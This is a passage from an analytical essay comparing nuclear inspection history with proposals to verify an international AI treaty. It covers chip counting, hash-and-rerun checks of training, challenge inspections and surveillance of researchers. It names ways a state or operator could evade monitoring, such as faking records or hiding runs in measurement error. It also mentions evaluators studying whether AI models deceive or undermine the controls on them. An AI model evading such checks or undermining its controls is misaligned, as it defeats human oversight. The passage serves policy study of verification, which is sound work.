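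Nobody has publicly shown that IAEA inspectors in Iran worked for a foreign intelligence service, as Americans attached to UNSCOM did in Iraq. But information from inspections can get out even without spies. The agency sends its confidential reports on Iran to member states, including the United States, and journalists often have them within hours. The reports list the quantities and locations of nuclear material, which would help an attacker, although Israel and the United States also had satellites and agents of their own.

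### The fight over access, 2025–2026

The agency withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons in June 2025, and on July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. On September 9, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared facilities, including the bombed ones. Araghchi presented the deal as protecting Iran's security and national sovereignty, according to the state broadcaster Press TV (2025). By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, according to Grossi's statement to the board (IAEA, 2025). But on November 20 the board passed a resolution demanding more information, and that same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

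In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (Najafi, 2025), Iran's ambassador to the agency argued that the attacks and the threat of more had made normal inspections "legally impossible and materially impracticable" at the damaged sites. He said the sites were probably contaminated and too dangerous even for Iranian technicians. He also asked why the board had never condemned the attacks. Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Grossi had repeatedly said that nobody should ever strike a nuclear facility, but the board did not say so in its resolutions.

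The safety argument is only partly convincing. In February 2026, the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium, so Iran evidently considered the entrance safe enough for vehicles. Iran has also declined to tell the agency the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had been due to visit on the day the bombing began.

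The security argument is stronger, because if Iran reveals where its uranium is, it may show a future attacker where to strike. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, starting a war in which they killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The agency had to stop its inspections once more. It had no access to any nuclear facility in Iran until June, and since then it has inspected only the Bushehr power plant.

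An interim agreement between the United States and Iran in June 2026 did not settle whether Iran would admit inspectors. According to NPR's *U.N. nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran*, Grossi argued that the text explicitly provided for IAEA supervision, which would require inspections. An Iranian deputy foreign minister answered that Iran would decide on inspections only as part of a final agreement that ended all sanctions. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in September. Russia and China had voted against the board's resolution, and either can veto any penalty in the Council.

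The two sides repeated their positions at the board's November meeting. Iran had refused in a letter to the agency even to discuss resuming inspections while President Trump was threatening Iran's nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It promised to resume meeting its obligations in full when conditions allowed. It also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program, and asked for assurances that the agency would keep what it learned confidential. The agency called the lack of information "a matter of proliferation concern", offered to return at short notice and suggested proceeding in gradual steps.

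Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that on November 19 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from visiting the bombed sites. Najafi replied that blaming Iran for the disruption confused the victim with the aggressor, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

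Both are partly right. Iran has a legal duty to report on its uranium and is not doing so. But the United States is demanding that Iran honor an inspection agreement at sites that the United States bombed and may bomb again. After a year and a half, the inspectors don't know the location of uranium that would be enough for up to ten bombs. Iran can still refuse inspectors, but it could not stop foreign aircraft from destroying the plants they used to visit. Outsiders' power over Iran comes from bombs and sanctions. Inspection has contributed information and a legal case against Iran, but it has not protected Iran from attack.

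### Inspection with and without consent

*Who watches the watchers* proposes judging an inspection system partly by whether it rests on consent and whether a state can leave without losing everything. By that standard, most inspections of the past sixty years were consensual. Brazil could decline the Additional Protocol, and Russia could close its bases to American inspectors without inviting an attack. Iraq had no such choice in 1991, and Iran falls in between, because it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty freely but later made many of its concessions under sanctions or threats.

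Inspections can be thorough even when they depend on consent. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. When it revealed this in 1993, it invited the IAEA to visit any place at any reasonable time. Inspectors examined production records and visited old weapons sites, including military ones, and found nothing to contradict the government's account. South Africa held its first democratic election in 1994. No outside power took control, and nobody seems to have used the inspections as a pretext for anything. But South Africa wanted the world to believe that it had disarmed, and a government with something to hide would not have issued that invitation.

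There is therefore good evidence that consensual inspections, including some very intrusive ones between rivals, leave the inspected states free. That evidence does not extend to inspections that a government accepts to avoid an attack. Such inspections disarmed Iraq, but they also helped foreign powers spy on it and bomb it. Iraq was also under sanctions and foreign air patrols, so its case is poor evidence about inspection by itself, but it does show how strong states may use inspectors when the inspected state cannot retaliate.

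An AI treaty between the United States and China would need both countries' consent, because neither could force the other to accept inspectors without risking a nuclear war. Smaller countries might have less choice. If one of them admitted inspectors to avoid the embargo or military attack threatened in MIRI's draft, its position would be more like Iraq's than South Africa's, and it would have reason to ask who else was reading the inspectors' reports.

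## How inspectors could check a data center

To check compliance with an AI treaty, inspectors would have to find the chips, get governments to declare them, confirm the count, establish what the chips are computing, protect any secrets they come across and settle any suspicions. Arms inspectors have long experience with most of these tasks, but they have never had to establish what a rival's computers are computing. A treaty that permits inference but bans large training runs would depend on their ability to do so.

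### Finding the chips

Under New START, each side used satellites to count the other's missile silos without needing permission. Satellites would also find the largest data centers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100 chips, but are less confident about smaller sites.

| H100s in one place | Time to perform 10^24 operations | How hard to find | When governments should have registered it |
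|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | About 1 day | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Difficult | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Very difficult | Year 2 |

Clusters of about 1,000 chips are the most worrying, because one could exceed the training limit in under two weeks and might escape notice. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so a secret cluster of that size would need at most 1% of them. Inspectors would depend on sales records, informers, and interviews with the people who install servers and cooling equipment to find it. Scher and colleagues also suggest visiting every aluminum smelter, since a smelter can use as much electricity as a large data center and would disguise one well.

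New chips would be easier to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI, and two or three companies dominate the special memory they use. Inspectors could monitor these factories and follow each chip to the building where it is installed. American inspectors did part of this job for missiles when they watched the gates at Votkinsk. The IAEA's system is a weaker model, because the agency receives reports of nuclear equipment exports but does not systematically verify them.

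No treaty requires anyone to register AI data centers, so their number is uncertain. By early 2025, a dataset compiled by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues listed about 500 AI supercomputers, which they thought represented only 10–20% of the world's capacity. If the world's AI chips are equivalent to 50 million H100s, at most 500 sites could hold the equivalent of 100,000 each, and at most 5,000 could hold 10,000 each. The true numbers are probably well below those limits, because the biggest sites hold several hundred thousand.

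Visiting every large AI data center would be a job of roughly the same size as the IAEA's, which covers more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. (Scher and colleagues count over 700 declared facilities, which probably leaves out the smaller locations.) But the same 50 million chips could form almost three million clusters of 17, just above the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Their plan would therefore move smaller clusters into larger, monitored buildings. The owners would keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do with rented ones.

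### Declaring and counting them

The Additional Protocol and New START both start with a declaration that inspectors can check. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, governments have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, with its location and the type, number and serial numbers of its chips. They must update the register at least every 90 days. New START's database worked in much the same way, but the two sides usually just reported changes to each other. Under the Scher draft, a government must announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead and wait for the international agency to approve it.

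The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic because the schedule Scher and colleagues attach to the draft allows two years to find the smallest clusters. A government that missed the deadline might be cheating, or it might not have found all the clusters yet.

Inspectors could confirm the count by random sampling, as they did with missiles. Suppose a data center declares 20,000 chips in 2,500 servers, but has secretly sent 1,000 of the chips elsewhere and left 125 dummy servers in the racks. If inspectors open 60 servers at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. They could then put seals on the servers and cameras in the halls, so they would not have to repeat the whole count on each visit. The IAEA has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, which would stop a government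 from reporting good chips as scrap.

None of this requires new technology. Inspectors who count chips learn little about the models that run on them. A company may still want to hide how it has connected its servers, and managed access could allow that.

### Checking what the chips have done

Inspectors would need to collect evidence while a data center's chips are working, because its operators can erase the records in minutes. Uranium enrichment, by contrast, leaves particles that inspectors can find years later.

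Traffic between chips is one source of evidence, because training a large model with the methods of 2025 requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does. Inspectors could therefore require low-capacity cables, which would let a data center run chatbots but not train large models. Inspectors would learn nothing about what users type. The restriction might not work for long. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately plan for a future in which developers can spread training across distant data centers with little loss of efficiency. Slow connections would then be much less of an obstacle.

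A more thorough method is to have the operator keep a record of the chips' work and then test the record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses several ways to do this. For a permitted training run, this method might work as follows.

During training, the computers save a copy of the model at regular intervals, say 10,000 times in all. For each copy, the operator computes a hash, a short string of characters that would change if any number in the model changed. Nobody can reconstruct the model from its hash. The operator gives the inspectors these hashes, along with hashes of the code and training data, and keeps everything else.

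The inspectors then choose 50 of the 10,000 stretches at random. For each, the operator loads the code, the data and the saved copy from the start of the stretch into a small group of computers that both sides have examined and locked up. These computers repeat the calculation and compare the result with the hash the operator supplied earlier. The inspectors learn only whether the two match. If the operator had faked a tenth of the record, the chance that all 50 picks would miss the fakes would be about 0.5% (0.9 to the fiftieth power). Repeating the 50 stretches would take half a percent of the original computing.

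New START's warhead counts relied on the same principles. The host had to commit to its numbers before the inspectors chose a missile, and it could cover whatever they did not need to see.

The locked computers could also check a chatbot service by rerunning a sample of conversations and confirming that an approved model had produced the answers. Inspectors would not see the conversations, but customers and the company that owned the model would have to trust that the computers did not leak anything.

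An accurate record might still be incomplete. An operator could describe its chatbot honestly but omit a secret training run that some of the chips ran at night. Inspectors would therefore also need to check that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did, for example by measuring how much electricity they used. This resembles the IAEA's search for material unaccounted for, but the measurements would have to be very accurate. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed perform about 10^25 operations in a month, so an error of 10% could hide a training run of 10^24 operations. At a site with 100,000 chips, an error of 1% could hide a run of the same size.

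### Which methods are ready

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, propose six largely independent layers of verification. Their proposal draws on 18 expert interviews and earlier research. In principle, a complete version of any one layer could catch violations by itself, so a government would have to defeat all six to cheat without being caught.

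| Layer | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | Could give the fullest account of what the chips did | Governments may not trust the manufacturer; insecure chips might need replacing |
| Taps on the connections between chips | Inspectors could add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors, combined with reruns | Inspectors could add them to existing chips | An operator might design code or data to fool the rerun |
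| Whistleblower programs | Could start soon | Success depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Could start soon | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | A government can use it without the other side's cooperation | Other governments may be unable to check the findings |

The layers that could start soonest are familiar from arms control, but their results are the least predictable. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the chips' security features, the taps and the sensors until engineers make substantial progress. The same AI computation can give slightly different results when repeated, so inspectors need a way to tell harmless differences from a false record. They also need a way to predict how much power an honest operator's work should use. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs, perhaps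 with volunteer companies, and exercises in which experts try to defeat the equipment.

Harack and colleagues similarly judge that governments could not verify rules on data-center computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. In one version of their plan, governments would install monitoring equipment in data centers and run the confidential checks in another data center, built for that purpose, that both sides had verified.

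Existing hardware is good enough for less demanding agreements. Harack and colleagues think governments could already verify that members of a shared project were contributing computers to it and using them for the agreed purpose. A country could also agree to send chips to another country if it accepted some risk of misuse. Neither arrangement requires a government to prove what its own most secret computers are doing.

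If an AI treaty took effect tomorrow, inspectors could much more reliably confirm that a data center was switched off than prove that a running one was doing only permitted work. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty therefore requires operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot adequately verify. This would make the treaty safer but could interrupt services that people rely on, so governments would have a strong incentive to develop monitoring equipment before they signed.

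Some of the equipment could also give outsiders more power than arms inspectors have ever had. Scher and colleagues say chips might eventually include remote deactivation. The council governing an AI treaty could then switch off a country's chips if it could not verify compliance, whereas the IAEA cannot switch off a reactor. Baker and colleagues advise caution about such dual-purpose tools and suggest requiring several parties to approve their use. On the council that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would both have to agree. This would protect them from each other, but it would not protect a third country that both wanted to punish.

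Baker and colleagues mention that improved lie detection might make interviews more useful, but warn that others could abuse the technology. For example, Kerr-McGee asked its workers about their union membership and affairs, and an employer could use better lie detection to check the answers to such questions.

### The proposal by Scher and colleagues

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that combines most of these methods. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations, require monitoring of those above 10^22, and limit further training of existing models to 10^23. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to any cluster larger than 16 H100s.

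Suppose a group of Canadian hospitals wants to train a model to read medical scans, using 5 × 10^22 operations. This would take 64 H100s about nine days. Unless the agency has created an easier procedure for medical models, the hospitals must let its staff examine all the code and training data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the data center must both approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. The inspectors check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and they may not take data or storage devices out of the building. Once training starts, the agency can ask for copies of the model and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

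IAEA inspectors check what a nuclear fuel plant has done with its uranium, but the plant does not need their permission to start work. Scher and colleagues find better precedents inside the United States, where the nuclear regulator places two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant and a slaughterhouse cannot operate without a federal inspector present. Those inspectors answer to a government that the owners can sue and vote against, whereas Canadian hospitals would have no such recourse against a Chinese or American inspector.

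Continuous access would also require a large staff. If each of 500 sites had two inspectors on duty at all hours, and each post took five people to fill, the agency would need 5,000 inspectors, twice the IAEA's entire staff. They would be hard to recruit. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million.

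At military and intelligence data centers, the draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. This is stricter than the American version of the Additional Protocol, which lets the United States exclude such sites altogether. But the draft relies most on monitoring equipment at the sites where a government could most easily tamper with it.

The draft gives a country 24 hours to open a suspected site to a challenge inspection, while the Chemical Weapons Convention allows 108 hours after the inspectors land. Before the site opens, the draft lets officials from another member search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country can receive up to 20 challenge inspections a year.

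Under the AI draft treaty, a challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the governing council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The chemical convention avoids this by barring the accused from voting. The veto makes the AI draft weakest where it is most needed, because if American intelligence found a suspicious building in China, China could keep inspectors out without breaking this part of the treaty. The United States could still ask for an explanation, impose sanctions or leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence anyway, and the agency would share everything it learned with both.

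### Inspections that need no accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a different way to start an inspection. A worldwide monitoring network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing patterns, and measurements that companies volunteered. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important data centers, and would visit other sites when the data looked odd or a government asked. Certain anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another.

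Their model for the network is the organization that monitors the world for nuclear tests. Its system is designed to include 337 facilities, and much of it has been operating for years even though the test-ban treaty is still not in force. An AI network could likewise start with whatever data governments and companies were willing to share.

Automatic triggers would address the problem that has left challenge inspections unused since 1997. An inspection would be less insulting if everyone knew that an electricity meter reading had triggered it. Adding automatic triggers to the draft by Scher and colleagues would also remove the American and Chinese vetoes.

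The triggers would need careful adjustment, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave for later work. Suppose the network monitors 1,000 data centers, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a false alarm on any given day. Inspectors would face about one false alarm a day. Companies would soon complain if inspectors investigated every one, but making the alarms less sensitive would let a violator stay just below the threshold.

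The network would also be better at monitoring declared sites than at finding hidden ones. A government hiding a data center would not share measurements from it, and might control the electricity data. Chip export records and foreign satellite images would be harder to falsify. Even if good evidence triggered an inspection, the government might refuse to let inspectors in, since no trigger can force it to.

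Scher and colleagues' proposal would give inspectors much stronger control over known chips but intrude more on national sovereignty. The proposal by Andersson Sundén and colleagues would place fewer demands on most sites, and it has a better way to start an inspection when two powerful countries disagree. A treaty could combine the two by keeping inspectors at the largest data centers and using automatic triggers for everything else.

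### What AI companies already show outsiders

Even without a treaty, some AI companies have started to admit outside evaluators. In February and March 2026, the nonprofit METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning.

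In October, Anthropic gave six METR evaluators access similar to an employee's, along with company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Some details, such as those about computing and training, could help competitors or malicious people (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The evaluators therefore see more than they can publish, and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

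In its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was still allowed to disclose the removals and describe in general terms what was missing. Chemical-weapons inspectors similarly have to assess in their reports how much access they received.

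On November 16, OpenAI announced a more limited program in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo is allowed to explain the limits on its work publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception.

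OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to do anything.

More outside organizations may become involved. In a voluntary accord with the White House signed in September 2026, companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It is also in early discussions with several others, including the AI company Hugging Face.

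These arrangements differ from treaty inspections in who controls them. The company chooses its evaluators, agrees with them on what they will examine, and sometimes pays them, whereas a country under IAEA safeguards cannot replace the agency with an inspectorate it prefers. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, although the company says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

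The evaluators also have a different task from treaty inspectors. They may watch a model during training and talk to the people building it, which would help them judge whether it is dangerous. Treaty inspectors would check whether a country had more chips than it declared or was using them for something forbidden, and might never get that close to a model. METR has no right to search a building that Anthropic has not offered to show it. If Anthropic sent the evaluators home, it would break a public promise, but China would have no treaty right to demand their return.

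## Where data centers differ from weapons sites

A missile silo has one purpose, so an American inspector who looks into a Russian one learns about missiles and little else. A large data center might run a chatbot, a bank's fraud checks and a military intelligence program on the same chips in a single day. An inspector looking for a forbidden AI training run could learn something about all three.

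### Permitted and forbidden work on the same machines

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have a general explanation of why arms control is so rare, which Daley (2026) applies to AI in *Proving the Negative*. Each government needs enough transparency to tell whether its rival is complying, but the access that reassures one side may reveal weaknesses which that side could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is enough to check compliance without revealing too much. The problem is worst when satellites can't show enough and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and forbidden activities go on side by side.

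Suppose inspectors need to read a data center's electricity use at least once an hour to notice a hidden training run, and the host fears that more than one reading a minute would reveal secrets. Both sides could accept any frequency between those limits. If the inspectors needed a reading every second, no frequency would suit both.

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, compare technologies by how easily an outsider can tell their military uses from their civilian ones and by how much civilian life depends on them. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are harder to tell apart, and they see more that is unrelated to the inspection when civilian life depends more on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe contrast missiles in silos with biotechnology, and Daley puts AI chips between the two. Chemicals also belong in the middle.

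| Technology | Telling military from civilian uses | Place in civilian life |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Easy, because silos are large, stay put and show up on satellite images | Small |
| Chemicals | Easy for sarin, hard for ingredients that industry also uses | Large |
| Biotechnology | Hard, because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for weapons | Large |
| AI chips | A big cluster is easy to see, but its work is hard to identify from outside | Large |

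Biotechnology is a discouraging precedent because the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate. Daley says that ordinary disputes over trade secrets, biodefense and export controls also contributed to the failure of negotiations to create one. The chemical industry is a more encouraging precedent. It is at least as important to civilian life as computing was until recently, and inspectors have visited its plants for decades without taking control of the industry.

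Chemical inspectors can often look for a particular substance. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, while one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Data center inspectors would therefore have to judge whether a model's abilities are dangerous. An agency that judged everyone's software this way would be powerful, and its decisions would be hard to contest.

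Scher and colleagues avoid most of this by counting operations. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. An inspector who counts operations doesn't need to know what the model is for. As a result, the treaty forbids some harmless large models and allows any dangerous small ones.

Negotiators can also reduce how much the uses overlap. Scher and colleagues want governments to avoid keeping AI chips in the same buildings as ordinary computers. They also suggest limiting some chips' numerical precision to help separate AI from other computing. A government could hardly reorganize its breweries and vaccine plants to make inspection easier, but it could move its intelligence agencies' computers out of a building that runs a chatbot. This would cost money, and Scher and colleagues think the inconvenience might sometimes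 outweigh the benefit.

### How better monitoring could make agreement harder

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have been useful, but they might also have spied. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, says that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection.

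Daley draws a warning from this for AI. He considers an agreement much milder than a halt, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Better software would help the monitors notice an undeclared run, but it would also help them extract secrets from the same data. Patterns in chip use and breakdowns, combined with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific publications, might reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments or how fast a country could mobilize its computers. A government would also have to worry that its rival could infer more from stored data years later, with better tools.

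In the example of the electricity readings, better software might let inspectors manage with one reading every three hours instead of one an hour. But if the host learned that the same software could extract its secrets from much sparser data, it might refuse to provide more than one reading every six hours. The two sides could then no longer agree on how often to take readings, even though the monitoring had improved.

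Domestic politics could make this worse. Daley cites Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification for the point that instruments cannot determine how much verification is enough. During the test-ban debate, experts worried that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was possible but difficult. Opponents of the ban assumed that cheaters would manage it easily, and treated any remaining possibility as a reason to reject the treaty. Opponents of an AI agreement could do the same with every imaginable method of hiding a training run. Their doubts would lead to demands for more access, which would increase the other side's fear of spying.

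Daley gives no example of better monitoring wrecking a negotiation, and the later history of the test ban partly contradicts his warning. Seismology improved, and in 1996 governments agreed on a treaty that bans underground tests as well. But seismometers work from a great distance and reveal little except earthquakes and explosions. Measurements inside a data center would reveal more about the host's business, so Daley's warning applies better to them. His point about politics has stronger support. The US Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999, partly because opponents thought some cheating could escape detection.

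Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. Monitoring equipment should release the answer to the compliance question and as little else as possible, and the host should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and disclosed. Engineers would have to test how much information leaks when inspectors ask many questions and combine the answers with what they know from other sources. Researchers have already measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks. Daley calls it "conjecture" that anyone could do so for a whole treaty, against a hostile intelligence service.

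Daley also wants mutually trusted experts to test possible ways of cheating, under conditions agreed beforehand, and to publish their conclusions without explaining how to cheat. This would make it harder for opponents to raise a new technical objection whenever agreement came close. Scientists from several countries spent two decades on joint tests of this sort before the 1996 treaty. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds, starting before governments settle into fixed positions. He wants the equipment to give warning during training, because detection comes too late once someone has trained a forbidden model and copied it.

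He says these measures would slow the cycle but not stop it. Filterability would protect liberty as well as state secrets, because officials cannot misuse information they never receive from the equipment. But it would not restrain the intelligence services. If governments got only a yes or no from the machines and didn't fully trust it, they would probably put more effort into watching people.

### From 16 chips to less than one in three years

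After eighty years of engineering, a nuclear bomb still needs kilograms of uranium or plutonium, but the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, and nobody knows where it will stop. Scher and colleagues note that today's models need far more data than people do to learn, which suggests that models could learn much more efficiently.

Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep unmonitored, would need two years to reach the forbidden amount of training. But if the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, the chip limit would have to fall equally fast to keep the same abilities out of reach. It would be about five chips after one year, two after two years and 0.6 after three. By then a single chip would be too many, and a few good gaming cards might do the same work.

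The safe limit could fall suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. Another invention with the same effect would cut the safe limit from 16 chips to about two, perhaps with little warning.

The threefold trend comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pretraining, the long first stage of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three other estimates, which lie between threefold and fourfold a year. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the true figure might be tenfold a year or more, and that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

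Scher later arrived at a much higher number. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines how little computing successive models from 2023 to 2025 needed to reach a given test score, and includes the later stages of training. The requirement fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how he combined the data. He expected it to fall about 20-fold the following year, with an 80% chance of a fall between twofold and 200-fold.

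A low estimate of gains in training efficiency comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or slightly less than twice as efficient each year.

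| Yearly fall in computing needed | Source | Limit after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Limit reaches one chip after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | Patel and Han, combined | 8.5 chips | 4.5 | 2.4 | 4.4 years |
| 3-fold | Trend in the treaty proposal | 5.3 chips | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold | Higher figure from Epoch AI | 1.6 chips | 0.16 | 0.02 | 14 months |
| 20-fold | Forecast from MIRI | 0.8 chips | 0.04 | 0.002 | 11 months |

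The highest estimates probably exaggerate the danger from a secret project. They measure how cheaply developers can match an ability that someone else has already achieved. Those developers can copy the leader's methods or train on its model's answers, but a project trying to build the first superintelligence would have no leader to copy.

The lowest estimate comes from training runs of at most 10^19 operations, 100,000 times smaller than the treaty's limit. The size of these runs matters because, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, many improvements help small training runs only slightly and large ones much more. This would help inspectors, because as the limit fell, the runs that could escape monitoring would get smaller and benefit less from new methods.

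The newest data are in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), which reports the loss of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026), a METR analysis, found that a logarithmic version of this measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year, since February 2026.

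The 16-chip limit would not necessarily have to shrink seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company uses more chips, which a treaty would prevent. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the jump mostly reflects a backlog: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and spare computing power at once. If so, the seven-fold rate would not last. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss leaves out everything models gain from reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches them to solve problems and write code, so abilities could be growing faster than the loss data suggest. The data don't support the view that progress has slowed, but they are not enough to calculate how fast the limit would have to shrink.

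Pachocki wants AI developers to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Unlike a limit on chips, a limit on loss would not have to shrink as methods improved. But inspectors would have to test the model itself, which is more intrusive than counting chips and happens after much of the training is over.

The calculation also doesn't show when a small cluster becomes dangerous. It starts from what 16 chips can do today, which Scher and colleagues consider safe. Nobody knows how many operations it would take to build a superintelligence with current methods, but suppose it is 10^27, a thousand times the treaty's limit. If methods improved threefold each year, the requirement would fall to 10^24 operations after about six years, and 16 unmonitored chips could then perform that many in another two. If they improved 20-fold each year, the requirement would fall that far in a little over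 two years. Governments might therefore be able to leave small clusters alone for some time, but they would have to guess how long.

Small clusters can already reach one of the proposed limits. Scher and colleagues would ban giving an existing model more than 10^23 operations of further training, but by their figures, 16 unmonitored chips could perform that many in about ten weeks.

### Watching researchers instead of buildings

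Scher and colleagues propose to keep the limit from shrinking by banning the research that shrinks it. The ban would have to be very effective, because if methods improved by even about 15% a year, a single chip could do what 16 do now by the end of a twenty-year halt.

Their draft restricts work on better training methods for general AI, on ways to spread training over many sites, and on faster or more efficient chips and the means to make them. An international office would classify each restricted project as banned or allowed under monitoring. The ban would cover funding, publishing and teaching as well as the research itself. If Patel and Han's result also holds for large models, the draft would have to deal with data too, and its definition of AI methods does mention collecting and generating data. Cleaning up text is much more common than designing new kinds of model, and much harder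 to recognize as dangerous.

Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers working near the boundary of restricted research and punished those who crossed it. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted subjects, or who now worked on related ones, perhaps with someone from the researcher's own government in the room. They could track these people's employment and put auditors inside organizations whose work looked too similar to restricted research. The treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website would also have officials monitor researchers' whereabouts, which the version by Scher and colleagues leaves out. This difference matters because many professions have a register of who works where, but few democracies record where their engineers go.

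The more people such monitoring covered, the more oppressive it would be. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the main hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions know the basics of AI. Monitoring only the critical few hundred would resemble the vetting of nuclear workers, but monitoring everyone who knows the basics would be mass surveillance.

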